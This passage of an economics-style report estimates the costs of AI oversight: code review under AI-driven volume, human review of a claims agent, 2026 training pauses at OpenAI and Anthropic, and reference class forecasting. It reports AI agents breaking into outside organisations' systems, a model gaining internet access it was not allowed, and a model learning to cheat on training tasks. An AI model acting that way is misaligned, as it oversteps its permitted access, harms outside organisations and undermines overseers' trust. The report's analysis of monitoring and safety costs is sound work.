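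Wang and Wang also found a controlled German study in which AI drafts of medical documents led to no significant increase in revisions by senior doctors. At UCI Health in California, researchers counted 1,804 edits to AI notes from 200 patient visits, or about nine per visit. They didn't measure how long the edits took, so nobody can turn that count into a staffing estimate.

### Software review

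Programmers reviewed one another's code long before AI wrote any of it, so much of the cost of code review would exist without AI. But AI can produce many more changes for people to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked staff to use AI to double their output within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and more than double that, 44.3, in April 2026.

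The company also had more developers by then, so the number of changes rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Combining these shares with the growth in volume shows how much the work changed. For every 1,000 changes in early 2025, assuming the starting shares apply to that period, the company had roughly:

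| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3.1 times |
| Reviewed by a person | 890 | 2,110 | 2.4 times |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 390 | 650 | 1.7 times |
| Reviewed by software | 190 | 2,600 | 14 times |
| Not reviewed by a person | 110 | 990 | 9 times |

The company's reviewers checked more code than before, but nine times as many changes went through without human review. To keep its earlier coverage at the earlier workload per reviewer, the company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had. Its actual spending on review is therefore a poor estimate of what its earlier standard of oversight would have cost.

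He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that undid earlier ones, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These measures can miss security holes, rare failures and code that becomes harder to maintain, so they don't show that the lost reviews were unnecessary. The company had given its staff AI tools without spending limits, and a company with older software or a tighter budget might see a smaller rise in volume.

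Open-source projects show a similar tendency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who submits the changes than with AI itself. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% for that group in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference predates them.

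Some of the cost falls on people outside the company that saves time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of reviewers in which 60.7% said low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one. When reviewers are volunteers, no company's accounts include their time, but an estimate of the cost to society should include it.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), another survey of developers, found no support for the idea that using AI to review the extra code removes the burden. Interviews suggested that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI review, which would explain why its users still report difficulty with volume. Of these users, 89% also said they check whether the AI's comments on a change are valid.

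### Paying for oversight that works

At the software company, the typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the company began using AI, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers have twice as many changes to approve and each is longer, they probably read some of them less carefully than before, although a reviewer can also read a change carefully and have no comments.

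Oversight of this kind is nominal, because the person in the process may not catch much. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but can't prevent it. Even an alert person can make things worse. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Every company had assured the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice.

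Pal and Bhattacharya's formula adds a penalty for mistakes that the agent makes alone, but none for mistakes that people make or miss. An estimator should add one or budget for measures that make such mistakes rarer.

Waymo's human assistants must pass a test for each type of request they handle, and they retrain every six months. Team leaders coach them monthly, using a sample of their past answers, and an assistant who makes a mistake must have further training before returning to live work. Tired assistants can log out, and the system reassigns their tasks. Aurora requires its staff to leave their desks during breaks. Neither company says what these measures cost.

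For the claims agent, the cost of effective oversight might look like this, with invented inputs and $60 an hour throughout:

| Item | Hours a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing 20,000 cases at six minutes | 2,000 | $120,000 |
| Three more minutes for each case | 1,000 | $60,000 |
| 1,000 planted test cases at nine minutes | 150 | $9,000 |
| Writing the test cases | 100 | $6,000 |
| Second review of 1,000 cases at nine minutes | 150 | $9,000 |
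| 40 hours of training for each of four reviewers | 160 | $9,600 |
| Total | 3,560 | $213,600 |

The work would occupy two people full time, but the insurer trains four so that each can spend half the week on something else. If that other work is useful, rotation adds only the cost of the extra training. Altogether, effective oversight costs 78% more than nominal oversight and adds $468,000 to the five-year estimate.

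The second arrangement costs the insurer an extra $93,600 a year, and whether it is worth the money depends on how many more dangerous cases the reviewers catch. Suppose 1,000 of the flagged cases each year are dangerous, and the reviewers catch 60% of them under the first arrangement and 90% under the second. The insurer then pays $312 for each of the 300 additional cases caught. If a missed case costs more than that on average, the second arrangement saves money.

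The 60% and 90% are guesses, but an operator can estimate its own figures from the planted cases because it knows which of them are dangerous. If all 1,000 planted cases are dangerous and reviewers catch 90% of them, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. For a single reviewer who sees 250 of them, it is nearly 4 points. With only 50 planted cases, it would be more than 8 points, which is too large to show whether a modest change in workload mattered.

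The same test can replace the guess about three extra minutes. The insurer could give reviewers six, nine and twelve minutes per case in different weeks and compare how many planted cases they catch. It should disguise these cases well, since reviewers who recognise a test will try harder than usual.

### Does oversight get cheaper with experience?

A company might expect its oversight costs to fall as the system improves and reviewers get faster. Waymo told Markey that better software had "materially reduced" requests for help per mile, and that it expected this to continue. It gave no numbers, but the claim is plausible because its engineers learn from each difficult situation. ISG analyst David Menninger also expects the share of AI decisions that need review to fall, though slowly. He predicts that only 13% of AI-enabled work will be fully autonomous by the end of 2027.

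The total cost of oversight, however, may not fall with the rate of human intervention. If requests per mile halve while a fleet drives three times as far, total requests rise by 50%. The remaining cases may also be harder. Menninger told ITPro that people typically review only the most complex cases, which take more time. If the claims agent's flag rate fell from 2% to 1% but the average review took twelve minutes instead of six, the insurer would still need 2,000 hours of review.

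Suppose instead that review time stays the same and the flag rate falls by 20% a year. Five years of human review would then cost about $403,000 instead of $600,000. But if traffic also grew by 25% a year, the cost would stay at $600,000. An insurer that needs someone on duty at all hours would save nothing either way, because it pays for the post even when there are no cases to review.

A forecaster could easily mistake the software company's reduced oversight for learning. The share of changes with a written human comment fell by almost half, so the human effort per change probably fell too. Yet people don't seem to have become faster at reviewing AI's work. After the company set its target, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to approval, though this elapsed time may include waiting.

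Reviewers' experience with one model may not carry over to the next either. The claims agent gets three model updates a year, and any of them could change which mistakes reviewers need to look for. At UW Health, a new template alone made the system much worse.

The base estimate should therefore keep the cost per case constant until the operator has its own evidence of a saving from experience. A lower flag rate is not enough, because the operator can get one by making the monitor less sensitive. The operator should also show that reviewers spend no longer on each flagged case, that they still catch as many planted cases, and that dangerous cases are no more common than before in a random sample of unflagged cases. At six minutes each, checking 5,000 unflagged cases a year would cost $30,000, which is more than the $24,000 that the first 20% fall in the flag rate would save.

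## Reports of incidents and pauses, and the costs that resist estimation

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped planned work, sometimes because of an incident and sometimes to prevent one. They published what they stopped and roughly for how long, which is useful evidence about the contingent costs of training advanced models, but they published almost nothing about the money involved.

### What the developers stopped

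In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI immediately paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI attributed this pause to both the incident and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and some smaller experiments were still paused on 1 September.

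A wider pause followed in September, after a research model gained internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October but didn't disclose this until 23 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause covered internal use of these models as well as their training (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship, because its researchers had safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

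Anthropic's July incidents happened while outside partners were testing its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier training environments (simulated tasks that a model practises on). By 31 August the outside evaluations and most of the training had resumed, though some environments still needed manual review.

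Before these events, Anthropic had thrown away three days of training in February after the model learned to cheat on its tasks, and had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April. In November it delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this delay, so in a lifetime estimate it counts as a planned prevention cost, while OpenAI's two pauses count as contingent costs.

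OpenAI wrote that meeping its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not give a figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), which is only part of the total cost.

The number of chips involved gives a rough idea of what idle computing might cost. Astra's training run used more than 100,000 of them, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If 100,000 chips had stood idle for two weeks, at the $2 an hour assumed earlier, the loss would have been:

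100,000 × 24 × 14 × $2 = $67.2 million

The 11 days in September would add another $52.8 million. The real loss on those chips was probably lower, because smaller training runs continued in August and OpenAI spent part of the second pause having teams of agents attack its own defences, which also uses chips.

Idle chips also don't add to a company's spending when it has already promised to pay for them. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing agreements at $475 billion over ten years and notes that it can't cancel most of them. One set of agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once the supplier has delivered all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic owes that money whether it pretrains a model in November or in January. The cost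 of the delay is the value of the work the chips would otherwise have done, and a company with more demand than capacity can use some of them to serve customers in the meantime.

To include pauses in the lifetime cost formula, a developer also needs to know how often they happen. OpenAI first paused development over safety in August, and did so again a month later. Even if pauses came at random and at a steady rate, two in a year would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every four years to seven a year.

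### What a reassignment costs

It is easier to put a price on people. In early April 2026 Anthropic began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Suppose each of them costs $500,000 to $1 million a year, including shares and overheads:

150 × $500,000 = $75 million a year

150 × $1,000,000 = $150 million a year

This range assumes the move lasted a year, but it was shorter. Anthropic set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer. A three-month move would cost about $19 million to $38 million. This cost also shouldn't be attributed to the July incidents, because the engineers had moved more than three months before Anthropic disclosed them.

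Even the smaller sum may not be entirely a cost of safety. Anthropic would have paid these engineers anyway, so its payroll didn't rise. But it lost their product work, which it presumably expected to be worth at least their salaries, so the salaries would be a minimum. The salaries also leave out the researchers who moved to safeguards and security, and the new features that the product teams stopped developing. However, reliability work also benefits paying customers, and Anthropic would have had to do some of it eventually. Counting half of the engineers' time as safety work gives an estimate of $9 million to $19 million.

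Another move began during the November delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have gone to safety, monitoring and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. If "dozens" means at least 24, at least 124 people are moving, and the lower salary gives $62 million a year. Without knowing when they will return, a forecaster could defend a total of about $15 million, for three months, or $310 million, for five years.

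### What a delayed release costs

For a delayed release, the sum looks just as simple:

Cost of delay = profit if the model comes out on time − profit if it comes out late

But only one of the two ever happens. Suppose a model would earn $100 million a month for a year, until a successor replaces it, and its developer holds it back for two months. With these invented figures, the cost depends almost entirely on what else changes:

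| What else happens | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|
| The successor still arrives on its original date | $200 million |
| The successor slips by two months too, at a 10% discount rate | $18 million |
| The successor arrives on time, and a rival takes a quarter of the remaining sales | $450 million |
| The successor arrives on time, and the delay removes a 5% chance of a $10 billion incident | –$300 million |

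In the last row the developer loses $200 million in sales but avoids an expected loss of $500 million, so the delay saves it an expected $300 million. The cost of delaying the insurer's claims agent also depended on what else changed, but the insurer could decide when to retire the agent, whereas a developer can't control what its rivals do.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week pause would use up about half of its lead. It would lose less if it made up some of the time, and Amodei expects smaller-scale research to offset part of the delay. It would lose nothing if its rivals slowed down as well, but they might speed up instead. In February 2026, Anthropic retreated from a promise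 to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument, which depends on what happens when one developer stops and the others don't.

Game theory can show what the value of pausing depends on, but it doesn't supply the numbers. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, models a race between two players. In the model, the value of pausing depends on how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, how much harm losing control of the AI would do, and whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these factors, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the other sprints. Nobody has measured how much the winner gains, and the model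 allows the harm from losing control to exceed that gain.

Past delays are of limited help in estimating the cost of a pause. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. Anthropic still took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026)). It might have earned more with an earlier release, but its accounts can't show how much.

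The company's growth then slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The slowdown could be due to the features that its product teams had stopped developing in the spring, but it could equally be due to rivals' new models or the difficulty of sustaining such growth.

The stock market's reaction isn't a reliable measure of the delay's cost either. Anthropic had been listed for 11 days when Amodei announced the pretraining delay, and its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise would imply a negative cost if the delay alone had caused it, but Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them. Investors may also have known about the delay already, because Anthropic had mentioned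 it in its prospectus in October.

An estimate for GPT-6.1 Astra also lacks a figure for harm. The model's sales revenue would have depended on whether customers preferred it to the Astra they already had, and OpenAI would have had to subtract from that revenue the damage the new model did to customers' systems. Because OpenAI didn't release it, nobody will observe either amount.

### Secret figures and costs to outsiders

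Delay is an extreme case, but other safety costs are also hard to estimate, and better data would help with some more than others. Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove. OpenAI knows how many chip-hours it lost in August and how many engineers worked on the new defences. Outsiders have only company-wide totals, such as the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If safety work took between 1% and 10% of that, it cost between about $90 million and $900 million. Outsiders would no longer have to guess if a developer published the staff hours and chip-hours spent on each safety measure and let an auditor check them.

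An auditor would also have to see the plans. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, so nobody can confirm the six-week delay. The objection is fair, though Tech Trenches also accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, given the legal risk of a false statement in a prospectus. An embedded evaluator who recorded planned dates in advance could confirm a delay, but still couldn't say what the model would have earned.

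Sometimes the company doesn't have the figure either. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, notes that the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anyone who counted Anthropic's incidents in June would have missed the April one, so a low count can mean that nobody has looked for incidents.

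Other costs fall on people outside the company. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each of them presumably had to find out what the agents did and whether they left anything behind. If each organisation spent 200 hours on this at $100 an hour, both invented figures, the total for 100 organisations would be $2 million, which would not appear in OpenAI's accounts.

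A survey of the affected organisations could replace the invented figures. Each would report its hours, outside bills and lost business on the same form. The total would still be too low if some victims never noticed they were affected. The estimate should also allow for benefits to outsiders. In September, OpenAI's agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing OpenAI's defences. Companies that use Brotli then had to install an update, but doing so fixed a flaw that an attacker might have found first.

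### Growing needs and shared work

Some safety costs rise as a system becomes more capable. Before July, OpenAI focused its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Astra's predecessor. In August, it widened the rule for Astra because of the model's skill at cyberattacks.

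OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, though the share varies a lot between kinds of work. If the monitored work costs $500 million a year, another invented figure, monitoring costs $100 million. If the amount of monitored work doubles, the cost of monitoring doubles too, even at the same 20% share. That share may also change. OpenAI expects that the models after Astra "will demand more of us".

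People can also become the bottleneck. In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to decide on each one that its software flagged. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Stopping 100,000 chips for four hours would waste $800,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so a developer with many false alarms needs people on call who can rule them out quickly.

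To forecast such costs, an estimator would need the monitoring share, coverage and review hours for several generations of models, along with some measure of each model's capability. OpenAI's 20% is a single data point, which is too little to show a trend. With four or five points, a forecast for the next model might be reasonable. A forecast for a model with unprecedented abilities would still be a guess, because a new ability can require a new kind of safeguard, as Astra's did.

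A different difficulty is that some work serves both safety and the product. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults ranging from rewards for cheating to broken tasks. Repairing a broken task makes the model better at its job and less likely to learn bad habits. Suppose the repairs cost $1 million, and the product team would have paid $600,000 to fix the tasks that hurt performance. The added cost of safety is then $400,000, or zero if the product team would have fixed everything anyway.

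Timesheets can separate hours spent on safety from hours spent on product work, but they can't divide an hour that serves both. An estimator can ask the product team what the company would have saved by dropping the safety goal, which requires an honest answer, or can follow an accounting rule, such as splitting the hour in half. More data won't show which rule is correct, but a company that keeps to one rule can compare its costs from year to year.

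### Unsolved problems and rare disasters

A developer that decides to pay 50 researchers $1 million a year each for five years knows that it will spend $250 million on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, but not whether this is enough. Anthropic calls the subject "unsettled science" and admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the July incidents. In a study in which Claude searched for ways to correct such failures, Anthropic also notes that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure.

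Anthropic's security work in the spring also had an undefined scope at first, and the company limited it by writing exit criteria. It has published no such criteria for the pretraining delay, which it will extend if progress on safety by January isn't good enough. An agreed test of "good enough" and records of how long similar problems took to solve would make it possible to estimate the cost of this research. Spending records alone aren't enough, however many years they cover, because they don't show how much of the problem is left.

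Rare disasters are harder still to estimate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei warned in September that misaligned agents might be able to cause damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars within 6 to 12 months. If the damage were $300 billion, a yearly chance of 1% would add $3 billion a year to a lifetime estimate, while a chance of 0.01% would add $30 million. There is no record of past disasters to help choose between these probabilities.

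A clean record says surprisingly little about the chance. If p is the yearly chance of a disaster and none has happened in n years, the highest p that is still consistent with the record, at the usual 95% level, satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After ten quiet years, p could be as high as 26%. It would take about 300 quiet years to bring that upper limit down to 1%, and by then AI systems would have little in common with those at the start.

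Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data. When Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, it found that its models had broken into three organisations, or one for every 47,000 runs. A developer that kept such counts for each model could tell whether small incidents were becoming more frequent, but it would still have to guess what share of them might have turned into a disaster.

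Better data can narrow the probability, but the size of the loss may have no limit. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the end of humanity has no agreed price. The company's own loss is limited, because its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at about $1.3 trillion. Any damage beyond what the company can pay falls on everyone else, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing the worst cases.

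## Outcomes of past projects: reference classes and the correction of optimism bias

An estimator can price every task, audit and pause and still arrive at a total that is too low. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) compares the forecast and final costs of large transport projects. In inflation-adjusted terms, rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. The forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. Because these errors are so regular, an estimator can measure them in finished projects and correct a new forecast accordingly. AI safety work has few finished projects, so the estimator has to use records from other fields and judge how far they apply.

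### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

Flyvbjerg thinks these overruns happen because planners are either honestly optimistic or understate costs on purpose to win funding ahead of rival projects. He argues that poor data and crude models can't explain the overruns, because they would make some forecasts too high and others too low, and the errors would average out near zero. Forecasters would also have learned from those errors over the decades.

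The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky traced honest optimism to what Kahneman later called the "inside view", in which people imagine how their own project will go and pay too little attention to how similar projects went. Kahneman did this himself on a team that was writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Then one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he rated this team slightly below average. The team carried on and took eight years, and schools rarely used the result. The expert had known about the other teams but hadn't thought of them when he made his own forecast.

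Telling forecasters about past overruns won't help if they lowered their cost estimates on purpose. Flyvbjerg therefore wants independent bodies to review forecasts, and suggests professional or even criminal penalties for people who consistently mislead.

In AI safety work, the direction of the bias depends on who is forecasting. A team that wants its insurer to approve a claims agent gains from a low estimate of oversight costs, while a company that opposes a new rule gains from a high estimate of what the rule will cost. Forecasts of regulatory costs have often been too high, and adding an uplift to that company's estimate would make it less accurate.

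### The method, worked on ten projects

In reference class forecasting, the estimator corrects a forecast by choosing a class of finished, comparable projects, collecting their overruns, and adding an uplift that would have covered the overruns in a chosen share of those projects.

Say the insurer in the worked example finds ten finished projects like its own, with these invented overruns: −10%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 80%, 150% and 400%. The corrected estimate is:

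Corrected cost = base estimate × (1 + uplift)

| Figure | How to find it | Uplift | Lifetime cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base estimate | – | – | $3.3 million |
| P50 | Midway between the fifth and sixth overruns | 25% | $4.1 million |
| P80 | The eighth overrun | 80% | $5.9 million |
| Mean | Sum of all ten, divided by ten | 73% | $5.7 million |

The mean is almost as high as the P80 because of a single project, whose 400% overrun contributes 40 of the 73 percentage points. The other nine projects have a mean overrun of 37%, which gives an estimate of $4.5 million. If the worst project had overrun by 800%, the mean would be 113% and the estimate $7.0 million, but the P50 and P80 would not change, because they depend on the order of the projects and the worst project would still be last.

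Flyvbjerg recommends the P50 for investors with many projects, who can use savings on some to cover overruns on others, and the P80 or higher for anyone with one project and no further funds. But an investor with many projects should budget for the mean, because the P50 is too low when overruns are as lopsided as these. Ten agents with a base estimate of $3.3 million each and exactly these ten overruns would cost $57.1 million in total, while ten P50 budgets add up to only $41.3 million.

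Planners of some large projects use several percentiles at once. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) describes a "20-50-70" approach, in which planners accept a 20% risk of overrun when deciding whether the project is worth doing, a 50% risk when setting the budget, and a 70% risk when setting the team's target. The insurer would consider whether the agent is still worth having at $5.9 million, budget $4.1 million, and give its team a target of $3.5 million.

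Ten projects are too few for a real forecast. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, write that the minimum to start with is typically 20 to 30. If one project in ten costs more than double its estimate, a random reference class of ten has a 35% chance of containing no such project, and the estimator would not learn from it that such overruns happen. With 30 projects, that chance falls to 4%.

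### The British uplifts

The UK began to require this correction for large transport projects in 2004, with uplifts that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had calculated for the Department for Transport:

| Type of project | Finished projects in the class | P50 uplift | P80 uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

For IT, they had no distribution of overruns and gave only a range of 10% to 200%, from a 2002 review by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. In the worked example, that range gives a cost between $3.6 million and $9.9 million. Mott MacDonald had data on only 50 finished projects of all types.

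In the February 2026 edition of its manual, the UK government tells appraisers to correct for optimism bias at the start, using the average past errors of their own organisation or of similar bodies. Appraisers without such records can use the generic percentages in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*. According to the manual, operating costs, like building costs, usually turn out higher than planned.

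Appraisers may later reduce the uplift in proportion to the risk they have prevented. At P50, the insurer's uplift is $825,000. If $275,000 of that reflects the risk of rising audit fees, and the insurer pays $50,000 extra for a fixed-fee contract, it can remove the $275,000 and add the $50,000 to its base estimate, which lowers the corrected total from $4.1 million to $3.9 million.

This rule also makes it easy for optimism to return. Mott MacDonald's starting uplift for unusual civil engineering was 66%, and it attributed 35% of that to inadequate business cases. A team that judged its own business case to be sound could therefore cut the uplift by 23 percentage points. Flyvbjerg and Budzier advise being suspicious of such reductions because nobody can test them at the planning stage. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) allows them only with strong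 evidence that a project differs from past ones.

One danger of a generous uplift is that people spend a reserve because it is there. The UK government's answer is for the organisation to use the figure to plan its overall reserves, and normally not to give the money to the project team.

### The Edinburgh tram and other tests

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed the business case for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. The promoter had added 25% to its base estimate of £255 million for contingency and optimism, giving a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts instead and got £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. It warned that even these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts apply to projects that are ready for approval and Line 2 was at an earlier stage.

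Flyvbjerg and Budzier later examined the Edinburgh tram for a public inquiry. The project team said in 2005 that it was more than 95% certain of staying within its funding, but data available at the time suggested a 20% risk of exceeding it. The team's own risk analysis, which relied on expert judgement, put the P90 overrun at 15%. The actual overrun was 52% after inflation.

An overrun of 52% lies between the P50 and P80 uplifts for rail, so a P80 correction would have been just about enough. The comparison is rough, since Arup's figures were for Line 2 and the 52% is for the whole tram project, but it suggests that the method would have done much better than the team's own analysis.

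However, one tram project can't show that the method is accurate. Costs exceed a correct P80 budget one time in five, and a wildly excessive budget would also have covered Edinburgh's costs. A test would need to follow many projects with P80 budgets and count how many exceeded them. If the budgets were correct, about four projects out of 20 should exceed them, but chance alone could easily produce anything from one to seven.

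Flyvbjerg's evidence that the method is superior comes mainly from psychology experiments. In one, new students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers, when the average should have been about 50%. A second group was asked about their own and their peers' entrance scores before predicting, and their average was 20% lower. If that means a fifth of 84%, the outside view removed about half of the excess. But students guessing their rank have little in common with engineers estimating the cost of a tunnel. None of the several hundred real transport forecasts that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had reviewed was a reference class forecast, so that review couldn't show whether the method beats the alternatives.

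### What counts as an overrun

The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute both the size of the overruns and the explanation for them. They argue that comparing the final cost with an early budget mixes up bad forecasting with later changes to the project, and that a gap between the two figures doesn't show that anyone was deluded or lying. Flyvbjerg replies that the right baseline is the budget people had when they decided to build, because that is the figure they relied on. He also argues that changes of plan are common enough for forecasters to allow for them. *Appendix A How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* similarly counts any cost above the approved budget as an overrun, even though the changes may well have produced a better building.

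Whether to adjust an overrun for changes in traffic depends on the question. If the claims agent's traffic doubles to 2 million cases a year, the monitor and the human review cost an extra $650,000 over five years, and the insurer has an overrun of 20%. A finance director needs to know about that risk. But the agent has done twice as much work, and the original cost per case may have been right. Someone judging the team's estimating should put the real traffic into the original calculation and compare the result with what the insurer spent.

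Flyvbjerg's explanation for cost overruns is less well supported than his uplifts. The uplifts work whether planners were optimistic, dishonest or surprised by new requirements, as long as future projects overrun about as often and by about as much as past ones.

### IT projects: mostly on budget, sometimes disastrous

Software projects are closer to AI safety work than tram projects are, and their cost record looks different. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares the estimated and actual costs of 4,677 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. On average, a project cost 1.8 times its estimate, but the median project cost almost exactly what its planners had expected.

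Their *Author's clarification* (2023) reports that only 1,870 of the 4,677 projects (40%) went over budget, but 495 of them, about one project in ten, cost more than double their budget. The most extreme was a small software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. It alone adds about six percentage points to the average overrun for all 4,677 projects.

In the Oxford Olympics study's slightly larger set of 5,403 IT projects, the mean overrun was 73%, and 18% of projects ran more than 50% over budget. Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner put the average overrun of that 18% at 447% in their book, which is quoted in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* If both figures describe the same projects, the other 82% finished about 9% under budget on average, so the mean overrun is due entirely to the 18%.

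This fits poorly with the usual account of optimism bias, in which planners are routinely a bit too hopeful. For IT projects, the P50 uplift is zero and the P80 uplift is a little under 50%, well below the mean overrun. With these projects as its reference class, the insurer's estimate would stay at $3.3 million at P50 and rise to just under $5 million at P80, but the mean would be $5.7 million. A P80 budget would usually be enough, but it would still be less than such projects cost on average.

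The 2022 study found that the overruns fit a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For projects that cost more than double, the fitted curve and the counts above give:

Chance of costing more than k times the estimate ≈ 0.106 × (k ÷ 2)^(−1.3)

A project then has about a 3% chance of costing more than five times its estimate, and about a 1.3% chance of costing more than ten times. For the claims agent, those thresholds are $16.5 million and $33 million. Real projects exceeded ten times their estimates more often than the curve predicts, so 1.3% may be too low.

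The true record is probably worse than this. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for data and only 29 agreed, and firms that track their costs and are willing to share them may also manage projects better. The data also exclude cancelled projects. In Kahneman's curriculum example, that exclusion would have removed 40% of the reference class.

### Is AI safety too new for comparisons?

People who work on advanced AI can reasonably say that nobody has done their job before, but some managers of much more ordinary projects say so too. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,300 IT projects at 34 companies. They asked the managers of 219 of these projects to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. For 28% of these projects, the rating was 7 or higher.

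Overruns were about 5 percentage points larger for each extra point in a project's score, so projects that scored 10 overran by about 45 percentage points more than those that scored 1. Of the projects that scored 10, 37% went more than 75% over budget.

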